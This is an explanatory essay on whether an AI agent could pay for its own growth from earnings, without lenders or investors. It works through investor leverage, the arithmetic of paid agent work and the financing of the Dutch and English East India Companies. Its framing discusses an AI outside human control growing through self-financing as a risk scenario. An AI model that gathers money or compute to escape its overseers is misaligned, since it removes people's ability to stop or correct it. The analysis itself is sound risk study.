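# Whether an AI could finance its own growth from its earnings instead of from lenders and investors

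## How lenders and investors gain leverage, and what it takes to grow without them

A venture is self-financing when it pays for its running costs and growth with money it has earned. Most large ventures start instead with outside capital, which is money from lenders or shareholders. These providers gain influence over the venture because they can refuse to provide more money, attach conditions to it, or lay claim to what the venture owns. Economists call this influence investor leverage and have studied it mostly in companies that people run.

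An AI agent, meaning an AI model that carries out tasks over many steps with tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment account, can do paid work. It needs compute, the hardware and running time on which the model operates, and whoever runs it usually pays token costs, a charge for the amount of text the model reads and writes. If the agent earns more than it costs to run, it could in principle buy more compute, do more work and grow, with no lender or shareholder able to object. Some people who study AI risk think that an AI outside human control could reach a large scale this way. Whether it could depends partly on whether its earnings exceed its costs, and partly on whether those earnings could replace what lenders and investors provide to a venture.

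### Loans, shares and the hold they give

A lender gets a legal promise of repayment with interest, while a shareholder buys part of the company with no promise of repayment. *What Are Corporate Bonds?*, a bulletin from the SEC, the US securities regulator, compares shares with bonds, which are loans that a company raises from many investors at once. A bondholder receives only the interest and the original sum, however rich the company becomes. A shareholder's stake gains or loses value with the company, and the shareholder collects dividends if the company declares any. Bondholders are better placed in bad times because the company still owes them interest, and in a bankruptcy they have a claim ahead of shareholders.

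The simplest thing a backer can do is refuse to provide more money. A lender can decline to renew a loan when it falls due, and investors can decline to buy new shares when the company needs a second round of funding. Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, pointed out that a fast-growing company with good projects and no spare cash must regularly return to the financial markets, where investors can examine the company, its managers and its plans each time. A company that pays for projects from its own funds avoids this scrutiny, as well as the risk that outside money will be unavailable or expensive.

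Lenders also write conditions, called covenants, into the contract. These may cap further borrowing or require that debt stay below some multiple of earnings. When a large US company breaks a covenant, its lenders gain the legal power to demand the whole loan back immediately, according to Ebsim, Lian and colleagues (2026) in *Sophisticated Borrowing Constraints and Macroeconomic Dynamics*. Lenders rarely use this power. They usually waive the breach for a while in exchange for less borrowing, less spending on equipment and fewer acquisitions, and they sometimes push for a new chief executive. Earlier research cited in the paper found that around 15% of listed non-financial companies can be in breach in a given year. Typically, a company's physical capital grows while its earnings fall before the breach, and afterwards its capital shrinks and its earnings recover. Ebsim and colleagues attribute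 this largely to lenders restraining managers who like size for its own sake, though some companies in that much trouble would presumably have cut back anyway.

If a company cannot pay its debts, lenders can take its assets. The holder of a secured bond has a legal right to the property or equipment the company pledged, and other creditors wait their turn for the rest. The SEC notes that these may include banks, suppliers, customers and pensioners, so a venture can have creditors without ever having had an investor.

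Shareholders have less leverage because nobody owes them a payment on any particular date. Jensen's main example is the oil industry after 1973, when crude prices rose tenfold within a few years and filled the companies with cash. Managers kept spending heavily on exploration without having to ask anyone for money. Jensen cites estimates that each dollar spent yielded 90 cents or less in value, and in some cases below 60 cents. Shareholders eventually got some of the money out through takeovers and threats of takeover. Retained earnings, the profit that a venture keeps and does not pay out to owners, therefore free managers from investors' scrutiny, but a venture that grows on them may be wasting the surplus from one activity on bad projects in another. Investors also couldn't take over an AI that simply holds an account, because it has no shares to buy.

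### Why long voyages needed backers

Investors had close to full leverage in the early trade with Asia, because traders paid for nearly everything at the start and waited years for any return. European merchants of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries had typically formed a partnership for one expedition, divided the proceeds when the ships came home and dissolved it. According to Dari-Mattiacci (2017), in *Legal Innovations, Long-term Investments and the Birth of the Corporation*, that worked while a small circle of people who knew each other could supply the money. Voyages to Asia cost too much for such a circle. Harris (2020), in *Going the Distance*, describes fleets of large, well-equipped ships on journeys of several years, with capital from thousands of passive investors. These strangers would not have invested without something in return, and they got some part in decisions, the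 ability to sell their shares, access to information and a share of the profits.

According to *Characteristics of Early Joint-Stock Companies*, traditional debt was usually impractical for long-distance trade because of the risk to the principal. If the ship sank, an ordinary lender would lose the whole sum, having agreed to receive only interest in return. Merchants did use special "sea loans", which the borrower owed only if the ship arrived. A share suits this risk more naturally, because the investor who may lose everything also shares in the profits if the voyage succeeds.

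The English East India Company's first voyage shows how much a profitable venture could still need its backers. Four ships left England in April 1601 with about £28,700 in silver and under £7,000 in goods, and their commander returned only in September 1603. *The “Separate Voyages” of the Company* recounts that by then the company needed £35,000 at once for seamen's wages and royal duties. Plague had shut the London market, so the company could not sell its spices, and nobody would lend to it. A subscription for a second voyage had raised only £11,000. The company therefore required everyone who had put £250 into the first voyage to advance another £200, in return for a promise of £500 worth of pepper. In 1606 most members were inclined to drop the business. The first two voyages together made a profit of 95%, but the final payout came only in 1609. Spread over the ten years since the original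 subscription, the profit was 9.5% a year, when ordinary interest was 8%.

Those members could think of leaving because English investors committed money voyage by voyage, and the company's capital became permanent only in 1657. Dari-Mattiacci attributes the delay to investors' fear of the Crown, because the right to withdraw protected them from a monarch who might seize the profits. Even without that threat, permanent capital had a drawback for investors, which *The Emergence of the Corporate Form* (Perotti, Gelderblom and colleagues) calls a significant loss of control. The Dutch East India Company locked its investors in from 1602, though *The Formative Years of the Modern Corporation* (Gelderblom, de Jong and Jonker, 2013) finds that its finances developed more through piecemeal fixes than through foresight. Investors therefore have more leverage when a venture has to return to them for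 money more often. A company that has already raised permanent capital has escaped much of that leverage before earning anything.

### Four things "self-financing" can mean

The least demanding goal is to cover running costs. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a paper about AI agents that could keep themselves going, says that an agent's expected revenue over some period, such as a week, must at least equal the cost of running the model, plus outside tools, rented servers and storage, transaction fees, and the waste from failures and retries. An agent that meets this condition can keep running, but it may not earn enough to grow.

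Repaying the seed money, the sum a venture has before it earns anything, is harder. An agent that starts with $2,000 and earns a dollar a week more than it spends would need more than 38 years to pay the $2,000 back. If the seed money was a loan, the lender keeps a claim throughout. If it was a gift or the agent stole it, there may be no investor to repay, and the agent can skip this stage.

A venture can also pay for its own growth if it earns a surplus large enough to buy more capacity and nobody withdraws it. It is hardest to grow as fast as rivals who use outside capital. Those rivals have an advantage. *Capital Market Financing and Firm Growth*, by Didier Brandao, Levine and colleagues, matched about 150,000 issues of shares and bonds to the accounts of 62,653 listed companies in 65 countries, and found that growth accelerated as companies raised funds. In poorer countries the pattern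 is stronger for shares than for bonds. *Financing Firm Growth*, from the IFC, the World Bank Group's arm for private business, links share issues to a 13% increase in physical capital and bond issues to a 5% increase, perhaps because bonds commit a company to regular payments. Companies tend to raise money when they already have something to build, so these figures probably overstate the effect of the money itself.

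How much this matters depends on what the worry is. An AI only needs to cover its running costs to persist, but it would have to keep up with well-funded companies financially to outbid them for compute.

Four questions bring out how far a given venture has come:

1. Where did the seed money come from?
2. Did income cover running costs?
3. Was a surplus left over for growth?
4. Who could still stop the venture?

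When an agent's accounts look healthy, its dependence on a host can be easy to overlook. *Self-Sovereign Agent* gives the plainest case, in which an agent may have plenty of money but still run on one particular machine, so whoever shuts down that machine can disable the agent.

### The arithmetic of paid work

Suppose a job pays w if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. It succeeds with probability p, and it costs c either way. The expected surplus per job is

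pw − c

and the break-even success rate, the share of jobs that must succeed for income to equal cost, is

p = c/w.

If a job pays $100 on success and costs $20 to attempt, the agent breaks even at a success rate of 20%. If it succeeds 30% of the time, it takes in an average of $30 per attempt, spends $20 and keeps $10.

*Cost-of-Pass* (2025), a framework for comparing language models, gives the same rule in another form. It divides the cost of an attempt by the success rate to get the expected cost of one success, which here is $20/0.3, or about $67. The agent makes money if clients pay more than that for each success.

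Now let the agent spend all its money on such jobs, collect, and do it again. Each round its money grows by

r = (pw − c)/c

which in the example is $10/$20, or 50%. A seed of $2,000 buys 100 attempts, about 30 succeed, and the agent has $3,000. After ten rounds it would have about $115,000 on average. This is the whole mechanism behind the idea of an AI that earns its way to scale, and on paper it is very powerful.

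A rival with the same skills and $200,000 from investors starts a hundred times larger. If both grow at 50% a round, the self-financing agent needs twelve rounds to reach the rival's starting size, and by then the rival has grown about 130-fold. The agent can catch up only if the rival grows more slowly, for example because it runs out of work first.

The formula overstates the agent's profit in several ways. It leaves out fixed bills. An agent that clears $10 a job and rents a server for $500 a month must do 50 jobs a month just to cover the rent. The formula also assumes that failures cost no more than successes, but in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) one leading model cost an average of $664 per unsolved task and $101 per solved one. Higher failure costs can turn a profit into a loss. If the fee is still $100, the success rate 30% and the cost of a success $20, but each failure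 costs $60, the average attempt costs $48 and brings in $30. The break-even success rate rises from 20% to about 43%.

The speed of growth also depends on how long each round lasts, from spending the money to getting it back. The ten rounds above take ten weeks if each lasts a week, but two and a half years if clients pay after three months. *The Handbook of Financing Growth* (Marks, Robbins and colleagues, 2009) reprints an article by Neil Churchill and John Mullins on how a profitable company can run out of cash by growing too fast. How fast it can afford to grow depends on how long its money is tied up in unsold stock and unpaid bills, how much cash each dollar of sales needs, and how much cash each dollar of sales generates. The English merchants of 1603 had so much money tied up in unsold pepper that they couldn't pay their sailors.

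### How growth stops

One way is for the margin to turn negative. Jensen repeats the standard economic point that competition tends to push prices down towards the lowest average cost of doing the work. If other agents can do the $100 job more cheaply, its price will fall. At $60, the agent in the example loses $2 on every attempt, so making more attempts loses money faster. Jensen adds that this pressure is often weaker in new activities, so an early agent might have a good margin for some time. It would be unwise to project that margin over dozens of rounds.

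A shortage of jobs also limits growth. Suppose the market offers 1,000 jobs of this kind per round, and the agent can spend $20,000 on them to make a $10,000 profit. Any money beyond that sits idle. With $20,000, the agent grows by 50% a round, but once it has $100,000, the same profit adds only 10%, and the growth rate keeps falling. The agent can look for other work, but it presumably started with the best-paying work it could do.

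Finally, the amount of seed money matters a good deal, apart from how fast it grows, because a run of losses can ruin a venture even if each job is profitable on average. Suppose the agent takes its $100 jobs one at a time, and each outcome is independent of the others. If it starts with $20, it has about an 80% chance of eventually going broke. With $200 the chance is about 10%, and with $2,000 it is negligible.

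Independence matters even more. Suppose the agent stakes all its money each round on a single gamble with a 30% chance of returning five times the stake. The formula again gives r = 50%, but the chance that the agent has any money left after five rounds is about 0.24%. Paid jobs can also fail together, for instance if one platform closes the account through which all the clients pay.

Outside capital constrains a venture, but it also helps it survive losses. The English East India Company sent two ships on its fourth voyage in 1608 and lost both. The contributors lost their money, but the company continued because subscribers to the third voyage largely paid to equip a fifth, whereas an agent with no backers would have had to stop.

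## The Dutch East India Company, 1602–1623: paying for expansion out of sales

The Dutch East India Company (VOC) raised its share capital in 1602 and sold no new shares over the next two decades. Its founders expected sales to pay for its growth. Gelderblom and colleagues reconstructed its finances up to 1623 from branch ledgers, directors' letters and shipping records. Their reconstruction shows year by year how much of its expansion the company paid for from sales.

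The founders had some reason for optimism. Between 1595 and 1602 Dutch merchants sent 80 ships to Asia in separate ventures, most of which paid well. *An Admiralty for Asia* (Gelderblom, de Jong and Jonker, 2010) puts the average return for merchants who invested in every Amsterdam voyage at 27% a year. In 1602 the States General, the highest political body of the Dutch Republic, pushed the rival ventures to merge, largely because it wanted one strong company to fight Spain and Portugal in Asia. In return it granted the company a 21-year monopoly on the Asian trade.

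### How one fleet would pay for the next

Shareholders promised 6.4 million guilders in four instalments. The first three were around 2 million guilders each, enough to equip a fleet. The last, due in autumn 1606, was only 8.3% of the total, or about 530,000 guilders, because the founders assumed that by then enough ships from the first fleet would have returned for their cargoes to pay for the fourth. Money that is spent on ships, provisions and silver, recovered by selling spices, and then spent on another voyage is called circulating capital.

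The plan suited a company with an end date. In 1612 the directors had to present full accounts, and shareholders could then withdraw their money or put it into a successor company for the second half of the monopoly. The company had to fund anything that took more than a voyage or two to pay off, such as a fort, from the money left after equipping the next fleet.

The merger was also incomplete. A central board, the Heren XVII (Seventeen Gentlemen), set policy and prices, but six local branches, called chambers, equipped their own ships, sold their own goods and paid their own bills. A chamber whose ships came home late could therefore run out of money while another had plenty. Amsterdam took half of the business, Zeeland a quarter, and Delft, Rotterdam, Hoorn and Enkhuizen a sixteenth each.

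The plan worked at first in Amsterdam. The chamber borrowed up to 400,000 guilders in 1604 and early 1605 to prepare ships before shareholders paid their next instalment. Lenders charged 7% or less, while the company owed 8% to any shareholder who paid early. One ship came back in April 1605 after only 476 days, four more followed in 1606, and the directors paid off most of the debt.

### Why the money ran short by 1609

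Zeeland had a much harder time. It spent about 1.4 million guilders on ships for the first three fleets. The first of them returned in October 1606, but by July 1608 Zeeland had sold only about 204,000 guilders' worth of the company's goods. Delft got its first ship back in 1608. Enkhuizen and Rotterdam lost ships and had no spices to sell until 1610 and 1611.

War caused much of the delay. Nine ships from the first three fleets stayed in Asia as a naval force, and the others came to spend more than three years away on average, while investors in the earlier ventures had waited up to two years. The company had to feed its crews for longer, with silver that could have bought spices, and it owed them their back pay as soon as they landed. Zeeland alone paid about 137,000 guilders in such wages between December 1606 and July 1608. The ships also came home so worn that refitting one cost nearly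 as much as buying a new one, and the directors had not budgeted for this.

The goods that did arrive were hard to sell because Dutch merchants still had large stocks from the earlier ventures. The VOC had also taken over management of a fourteen-ship expedition that left in 1602 and belonged to a separate group of investors. Its directors wanted to sell those cargoes first.

No complete record of the company's early sales survives, so Gelderblom and colleagues worked them out from the directors' commission, which was 1% of sales. Zeeland's quarter of that commission had reached 6,500 guilders by October 1607, so the whole commission was 26,000 guilders and total sales were 2.6 million. Sales and share capital together came to 9 million guilders. The ships that sailed between 1603 and the end of 1607 cost 8.8 million, which left almost nothing for back pay, repairs or interest.

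The fourth fleet sailed late, in December 1607, and needed financial help to sail. The provincial government of Zeeland granted its chamber 300,000 guilders over three years. Enkhuizen sent no ship. Amsterdam increased its short-term debt by another 500,000 guilders in the first half of 1608 and let other chambers overdraw their accounts with it. To make the overdrafts safe, the chambers adopted common bookkeeping and inspected each other's books. The overdrafts moved cash to the chambers that lacked it but did not make the company as a whole richer. The company's loans fell due long before its ships came home, so the directors had to keep replacing old loans with new ones. In 1608 and 1609 they sent only three small ships to Asia, and the next full fleet left in January 1610.

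### Lemaire, the dividends and the end of the right to withdraw

Cornelis Matelieff, who had commanded the second fleet, came home in 1608 and warned that the company was achieving little in war or trade. He wanted a permanent base in Asia with a governor-general in charge. But the war already cost about 420,000 guilders a year, and between March 1609 and August 1610 sales brought in only about 450,000 a year.

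The liquidation date made it even harder to pay for a base. Shareholders who could leave in 1612 had no interest in forts that would earn money only after that. New investors had little reason to join a successor company if the old one had won no secure position in Asia. Matelieff concluded that the company should ignore the liquidation and carry on.

Isaac Lemaire, a merchant who had left the board in 1605 after a dispute over policy, learned of the proposal and in May 1609 petitioned Johan van Oldenbarnevelt, the Republic's most senior official. Lemaire argued that skipping the liquidation would be illegal and unfair, and that nobody would invest in a successor to a company that paid no dividends and showed no accounts. He also complained that debts were reducing profits and that the directors were enriching themselves. Lemaire wanted a narrower monopoly that would leave more room for merchants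 like him, but he was right about the charter. It required a dividend once the available cash reached 5% of capital. Even on his own scathing estimate, which put profits at no more than 2.3 million guilders over seven years, the company should have paid one in most years.

Lemaire also bet against the shares in a bear raid, selling them for later delivery at an agreed price and hoping to buy them for less before the delivery date. During 1610 he sold the 85,000 guilders' worth of shares he still held, presumably to meet these commitments. The States General responded by banning people from selling shares they did not own. The raid could embarrass the directors, but a lower share price took no money out of the company, which already had its capital and was not trying to sell new shares.

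The political side of Lemaire's campaign was more dangerous, because the States General might refuse to waive the liquidation. To calm shareholders, the directors awarded dividends between 1610 and 1612 that totalled 162.5% of capital, or 10.4 million guilders. This matched the return of the whole capital plus ten years' interest at the going rate of 6.25%:

100% + (10 × 6.25%) = 162.5%

The directors could now claim to have met their main obligation to shareholders, but they did not have the cash to pay the dividend. They offered most of it in spices, valued at the company's own official prices. Anyone who accepted had to find a buyer in a market where the company itself was struggling to sell, and many shareholders refused. By November 1612 the Zeeland chamber had handed over spices worth 38.5% of its capital. If the other chambers did about the same, the company had settled 2.5 million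 of the 10.4 million guilders in spices.

In July 1612 the States General allowed the company to skip the liquidation. *An Admiralty for Asia* dates the final decision to November 1613 and reports that the board had asked to withhold the accounts because it feared that shareholders would read them and pull out their money. The States General at first insisted on full accounts and on access to board meetings for shareholder representatives, but then gave way to avoid weakening the company.

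Shareholders could still sell their shares easily in an active market, but a sale only replaced one shareholder with another, and the company kept the original money. An unhappy investor could not buy up shares and replace the board, as in the modern takeovers that Jensen described, because VOC shares carried no votes. Directors sat for life, and provincial and city governments filled vacancies from a list that the company drew up.

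The waiver still did harm. Shareholders who had refused spices received 57.5% in cash, with a promise of another 42.5% in 1613 and 62.5% in cash or nutmeg in 1616. In effect, the directors made shareholders lend them the dividend. Gelderblom and colleagues also argue that the company could no longer raise money by issuing shares, because investors who had seen it set aside its charter would have wanted firm guarantees before buying more. That seems a fair guess, though the directors never tested it with a new issue.

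### The insurance contract of 1613

The dividend due in 1616 came to 4 million guilders. The chambers had never had more than a million in short-term deposits, so the directors could not expect to borrow the whole sum. On 1 March 1613 they insured their future sales instead. The contract guaranteed that the cargoes of the fleet about to sail would bring in at least 3.2 million guilders within three and a half years. If the cargoes brought in only 2 million, the insurers would owe the other 1.2 million, half of it in February 1617 and half six months later. Unlike ordinary marine insurance, which covered a particular ship or cargo, this policy also covered delay, although the company would have to reimburse the insurers when late cargoes came in.

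Shareholders took on more than 95% of the risk for a premium of 5%. In Amsterdam, the directors themselves owned 14.3% of the shares and underwrote 25% of the policy. Those stakes are hard to reconcile with older histories, which treated the contract as an oddity or as a trick that the directors played on gullible investors.

Returns probably did fall short of 3.2 million guilders, and the company needed the money, but it never claimed the insurance money. Gelderblom and colleagues think this was because most of the insurers were also shareholders waiting for the 1616 dividend. If the directors had demanded the insurance money, the shareholders could have demanded their 62.5%. These shareholders had no votes and could not withdraw their capital, but they had some leverage because the company was late in paying them.

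### Borrowing on the directors' own names

Sales recovered once the old stocks were gone, but up to 1616 they averaged no more than about 3 million guilders a year. After dividends and the bills for returning ships, the company could spend only about 2 million a year on new fleets, and about 1 million in 1615. The English company was doing better. Its seven voyages of 1609–1612 paid average dividends of 174%. Oldenbarnevelt thought the English were benefiting from Dutch military power without paying for it.

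In November 1615 the VOC's board decided to send out extra silver, buy up the spices before the English could, and use the additional sales to pay for a military offensive. Jan Pietersz Coen, the future governor-general, would be in charge in Asia, and he also had a plan to fund purchases from trade inside Asia. Silver shipments doubled from 1616, and sales rose from about 250,000 guilders a month that year to more than 600,000 by the end of 1618. Between December 1618 and December 1621 the company sent out 66 ships at a cost of almost 17 million guilders. Coen captured Jacatra on Java in 1619, renamed it Batavia and began building the base that Matelieff had wanted. Two years later he used extreme violence to seize control of the Moluccas, the main source of cloves and nutmeg.

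The company at last seemed to be paying for its growth out of sales, but the market could not absorb the goods. After 1618 sales stalled at around 4 million guilders a year, and in 1621 the company spent twice that on fleets. By April 1622 it had 1.4 million pounds of cloves in its warehouses and another 700,000 on the way, enough for seven or eight years of European demand. The cloves were worth almost 7 million guilders at the official price, but the company could not sell them all at that price. In September 1622 it also sold its entire stock of pepper to a group of merchants at a very large discount, and agreed to sell no more until the following June. An AI agent with too few paid jobs would be in a similar position, with money it could not use productively.

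The directors covered the gap with loans, which until then had been risky for them personally. Surviving bonds show that they pledged their own persons and possessions as security. In *An Admiralty for Asia*, Gelderblom and colleagues had read the charter as freeing directors from liability for all company debts, but they changed their minds because of these bonds and an episode in 1611. The Zeeland chamber had long delayed paying import duties, and the provincial government threatened to imprison the directors rather than seize the chamber's goods. Because of such risks, directors had often preferred to raise cash by giving buyers a discount for paying at once instead of after the usual nine months. The discount cost the company slightly more than 10% a year, well above the rate on a loan, but it exposed no director to a creditor's claim.

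In autumn 1617 the board spread the risk of borrowing across the chambers. Chambers now needed the board's permission to borrow, and all directors and their successors had to sign a contract that made them jointly liable, with each chamber answering for debts in proportion to its share of the capital. The arrangement also helped the smaller chambers borrow in Amsterdam, where the going rate that year was 5% to 5.5%, compared with 7.5% to 8% in Zeeland. By May 1620 the chambers owed about 5 million guilders, and Amsterdam had raised 72% of it. By March 1623 they owed over 8 million, more than shareholders had ever put in.

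The charter was due to run out at the end of 1622, and the directors wanted shareholders on their side. In April 1620 they paid a cash dividend of 37.5%, or 2.4 million guilders, but it won them little goodwill. In 1621 and 1622 shareholders published pamphlets urging the States General to refuse a new charter until the directors had published accounts. The directors promised to let a committee of shareholders draft the accounts, and in December 1622 they obtained a charter for another 21 years. They then obstructed the committee until it gave up a few years later. According to De Jongh (2010), large investors did gain a part in nominating directors, as well as a supervisory committee of nine.

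A debt of 8 million guilders could have bankrupted every director. By July 1622 the Zeeland chamber had begun to issue bonds that its bookkeepers signed and nobody personally guaranteed. These bonds went on sale in Amsterdam, where buyers seem to have wondered who was liable for them. In October 1623 the Amsterdam directors declared that nobody who signed a bond was personally liable for the debt, and they promised to make this explicit in future bonds. A 1621 ruling by the Supreme Court of Holland and Zeeland may have encouraged them. It held that the company, but not its directors, was liable to the victims of share transfers that dishonest clerks had faked.

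### Whether sales covered the costs

The estimates by Gelderblom and colleagues are detailed enough to compare the cost of the fleets with sales over the whole period. The sales years only roughly match the sailing years, and amounts are in millions of guilders.

| Fleets that sailed in | Ships | Cost of fleets | Sales | Period of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1603–1607 | 49 | 8.8 | 4.4 | April 1605 – February 1609 |
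| 1608–1612 | 33 | 5.2 | 7.2 | March 1609 – September 1612 |
| 1613 – early 1618 | 58 | 13.0 | 18.1 | September 1612 – April 1618 |
| Late 1618 – early 1623 | 73 | 18.7 | 22.6 | April 1618 – March 1623 |

In the 14 years from March 1609, sales exceeded the cost of the fleets by about 11 million guilders. Nearly 70 ships came home, and wages and other bills cost roughly 100,000 guilders per ship, or about 7 million in total. That left about 4 million, but the company awarded its shareholders 12.8 million in dividends. The shortfall of almost 9 million is close to the company's debt in 1623. The match is partly luck, because shareholders took some of the dividends in spices and the calculation leaves out interest.

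On these figures, the trade more or less paid for itself after the early years, even with a war and a growing fleet, but the company could not have paid its dividends without borrowing. Gelderblom and colleagues write that most of the borrowed money went into expansion. Both can be true, because cash paid to shareholders was no longer available for ships. A venture with no shareholders could have kept the 12.8 million as retained earnings, but it would have needed someone else to pay for the first fleets, which cost twice the company's sales up to early 1609.

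### Who still had a hold on the directors

Perotti and colleagues date the company's ability to invest for the long term to 1612, when the state overruled the shareholders and they lost control over their money. The company could then commit to Asia on a scale that its competitors could not match, and later profits made up for the shareholders' loss. In their account, this gave the Dutch a head start over the English company that lasted two centuries. The directors' conduct after 1612 fits this well. They withheld accounts for another decade and wore down the committee that tried to draft them. The board would have had trouble borrowing 8 million guilders for a conquest that many shareholders disliked if those shareholders had still been able to withdraw their money.

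Gelderblom and colleagues put more weight on the company's continuing need for outside money, which they think drove each of these legal changes. Once the directors had ruled out new shares, they turned to customers who would pay early, then to insurers and then to lenders. This seems the better description of the years up to 1623, because the company never went long without needing more money. The lenders' leverage was mostly indirect, though. The main limit on borrowing was how much debt the directors dared to sign for, and in 1623 they removed much of that limit by refusing personal liability.

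The state had more control over the company than the lenders did, although it contributed little money. Between 1609 and 1612 the States General gave 390,000 guilders in tax relief, which would not have covered one year of the war. But it had granted the monopoly and could overrule the board, and two or three of Amsterdam's four mayors were usually also VOC directors. Officials knew that shareholders could have had more power. In 1606 the government of Holland circulated a draft charter for a West India company in which shareholders would elect the directors and the largest shareholders would audit the accounts, but later drafts omitted these provisions.

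Because the state had to renew the charter, shareholders had some influence whenever a decision was near. The directors promised the 162.5% dividend while they were asking for the liquidation to be waived, and they paid the 37.5% dividend in cash less than three years before the charter ran out. In October 1623, with the new charter secure until the end of 1643, they awarded shareholders another 25% in cloves.

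## Asian trade profits and Bengal taxes as substitutes for money from Europe

While the directors in Amsterdam signed for larger and larger debts, Jan Pieterszoon Coen told them that the company could eventually stop sending money to Asia. On 5 August 1619, about two months after capturing Jacatra, he explained to them in a letter how trade between Asian ports could pay for the cargoes sent to Europe. Colenbrander's *Jan Pietersz. Coen: Bescheiden omtrent zijn bedrijf in Indië* (1919) reproduces the letter in full.

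The Dutch East India Company sent silver to Asia because Asian buyers wanted few European goods. *De Verenigde Oost-Indische Compagnie in de zeventiende en achttiende eeuw* (Gaastra, 1976) reports that the company's ships sailed out with half-empty holds and with chests of silver and gold in the skipper's cabin, and came back so full that skippers poured loose pepper into the gaps between the bales.

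### How cloth, spices and silver would pay for a cargo

Coen listed a series of exchanges, each supplying the goods for another. Cotton cloth from India would buy pepper and gold in Sumatra and spices further east. The spices would sell for more cloth at Surat, in western India, and for silver coins in Arabia. Pepper and sandalwood would buy Chinese goods, which would sell for silver in Japan.

One route shows how profits from trade within Asia could pay for a cargo to Europe. Suppose, using invented prices, that the company buys Chinese silk with 100,000 guilders' worth of silver it holds in Asia and sells the silk in Japan for 150,000 guilders in silver. It keeps 100,000, the amount it started with, for the next purchase of silk and spends 50,000 on cotton cloth on the Coromandel Coast, in south-eastern India. It then barters the cloth for cloves and nutmeg on the islands where they grow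 and ships the spices to Amsterdam.

The result depends on the margin in Japan and the cost of keeping ships, crews and garrisons in Asia. If that cost is 20,000 guilders a round, only 30,000 is left for cloth. If the silk also sells for 120,000 instead of 150,000, nothing is left, and the directors must send silver again to get any spices. Below that price, the original 100,000 starts to shrink.

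Most of these exchanges were much older than the company. Prakash (2008), in *South Asia and the Early Modern Indian Ocean World*, describes how merchants from Gujarat carried Indian cloth to Malacca and exchanged it for spices, and how a Portuguese state enterprise joined this trade early in the sixteenth century. The Dutch learned that they could hardly buy large amounts of spices without cloth, and opened four trading posts on the Coromandel Coast between 1606 and 1610. In 1619 Coen added the claim that a company with enough ships could link all these trades and do without silver from home.

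Coen accepted that his plan needed silver to start. He wrote that the company lacked only ships and "a little water" to prime the pump, meaning enough money to establish the trade. The directors were badly mistaken, he added, if they thought that 30, 40 or 50 ships could hold the best trade in the world. He kept asking for more capital in letters of July and October 1620, January and November 1621 and March 1622. The company supplied this seed money from Europe, sending 12.5 million guilders in silver and gold during the 1620s, more than in any other decade before the 1680s.

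### The part that force played

Coen also expected to fight for this trade. Van Goor, in *Empires*, analyses a memorandum of January 1614 in which Coen urged the directors to put war ahead of short-term profit and to attack Spanish and Portuguese bases across Asia, including Manila, Macao and Malacca. The Western Australian Museum's *Ruthless dominance in the Far East* quotes his view that "we cannot carry trade without war nor war without trade". In the August 1619 letter that lists the exchanges, he wrote that he hoped to take Lontor, in the nutmeg-growing Banda Islands, by force.

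The fleet commander Matelieff had complained that the Bandanese broke their contracts and sold to the highest bidder, as growers with several buyers would be expected to do. Jan Pieterszoon Coen conquered the Banda Islands for the Dutch East India Company in 1621. The company then replaced the population with Dutch planters, who used slaves to work the nutmeg gardens, so it no longer had to bargain with independent growers.

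This helped the rest of the Asian trade, because the company could now sell spices in ports where its rivals had to pay in silver. Van Goor thinks the near-monopoly gave the Dutch a head start. Prakash finds that privileges from local rulers also let the company earn considerably more than the usual profit on Indian textiles, and that some treaties fixed how much cloth it had to give for a quantity of spices. It is hard to say how much of the Asian profit would have survived in an open market, because the company avoided open markets where it could.

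### How much of the cargo Asia paid for

Gaastra used the directors' resolutions and the ships' papers to work out how much precious metal the company sent to Asia each decade and what its return cargoes had cost there. He also counted the bills payable in Europe, which company servants and other Europeans used to send money home. They paid cash into the company's chest in Asia, and the company repaid them in the Netherlands some months later. Amounts are in millions of guilders, and those after 1750 are provisional.

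| Decade | Silver and gold from Europe | Bills payable in Europe | Cost of return cargoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1620–1630 | 12.5 | no figure | 15.3 |
| 1630–1640 | 8.9 | no figure | 21.7 |
| 1650–1660 | 8.4 | 4.5 | 26.8 |
| 1670–1680 | 11.0 | 4.3 | 33.7 |
| 1690–1700 | 29.0 | 7.6 | 43.3 |
| 1720–1730 | 66.0 | 8.0 | 86.7 |
| 1760–1770 | 54.6 | 37.9 | 80.1 |

In the 1620s the company sent out about 81 guilders in precious metal for every 100 guilders' worth of goods it shipped home. By the 1650s it sent only 31. Bills covered another 17, and European trade goods, worth roughly half a million guilders a year in this period, covered about 19. The Asian branch seems to have paid for the remaining third or so of the cargo, 9 million guilders over the decade, out of its own income. By the same calculation, its contribution rose to about 13 million in the 1670s.

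Coen's plan came closest to working around 1650. Japan, Formosa (now Taiwan) and Persia were supplying so much precious metal that some people in the company thought Asia might send silver to Europe. In 1652 the government in Batavia asked the directors for only 200,000 guilders, all of it in small change, and the company shipped some silver and gold back to the Netherlands as a trial. Nothing came of the trial, but for a short time the company's Asian trade could nearly finance itself.

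These figures make the Asian branch look better than it was, because they leave out what the directors spent on it at home. The directors paid most of the wages of staff in Asia and supplied the ships. In the 1620s, 141 ships left the Netherlands and only about half as many came back, mostly because the others spent their working lives in Asian waters. In return, the Asian branch supplied cheap cinnamon, but probably not enough to pay for a fleet.

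### Why the surplus disappeared

Japan was the company's most important source of silver, and the company had no power over the Japanese government. In the 1660s the company took 14.5 million guilders in silver and gold out of Japan, more than the 11.9 million it sent from Europe. The Japanese authorities banned silver exports in 1668 and later made gold less profitable to export. The Japanese supply dropped to 3 million in the 1680s, while shipments from Europe rose to 19.7 million. The company had also lost Formosa in the early 1660s, and with it most of its Chinese gold. A venture that depends less on its investors can easily come to depend more on somebody else, as the company did on the Japanese government.

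Meanwhile European customers were buying more textiles, which rose from 24% of the Amsterdam chamber's sales in 1668–1670 to 43% in 1698–1700. Demand for tea also grew in the eighteenth century. Bengal supplied much of the cloth and Canton the tea, and merchants in both places wanted silver. The company could not pay for these goods by extracting more from nutmeg growers. *The East Indies* dates a more competitive phase in the Asian trade to the years after 1680, when monopolies and exclusive buying rights began to matter less.

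The Asian branch earned a profit for about a century after Coen's letter, but the company's own accounts show that profit falling quickly after 1696 and turning into losses after 1725. Between 1700 and 1750, Batavia received about 228 million guilders in precious metal and 101 million in goods from the Netherlands, plus 56 million through bills. The cargoes sent home in those years had cost 347 million, so the Asian branch received almost 40 million more than it spent on them.

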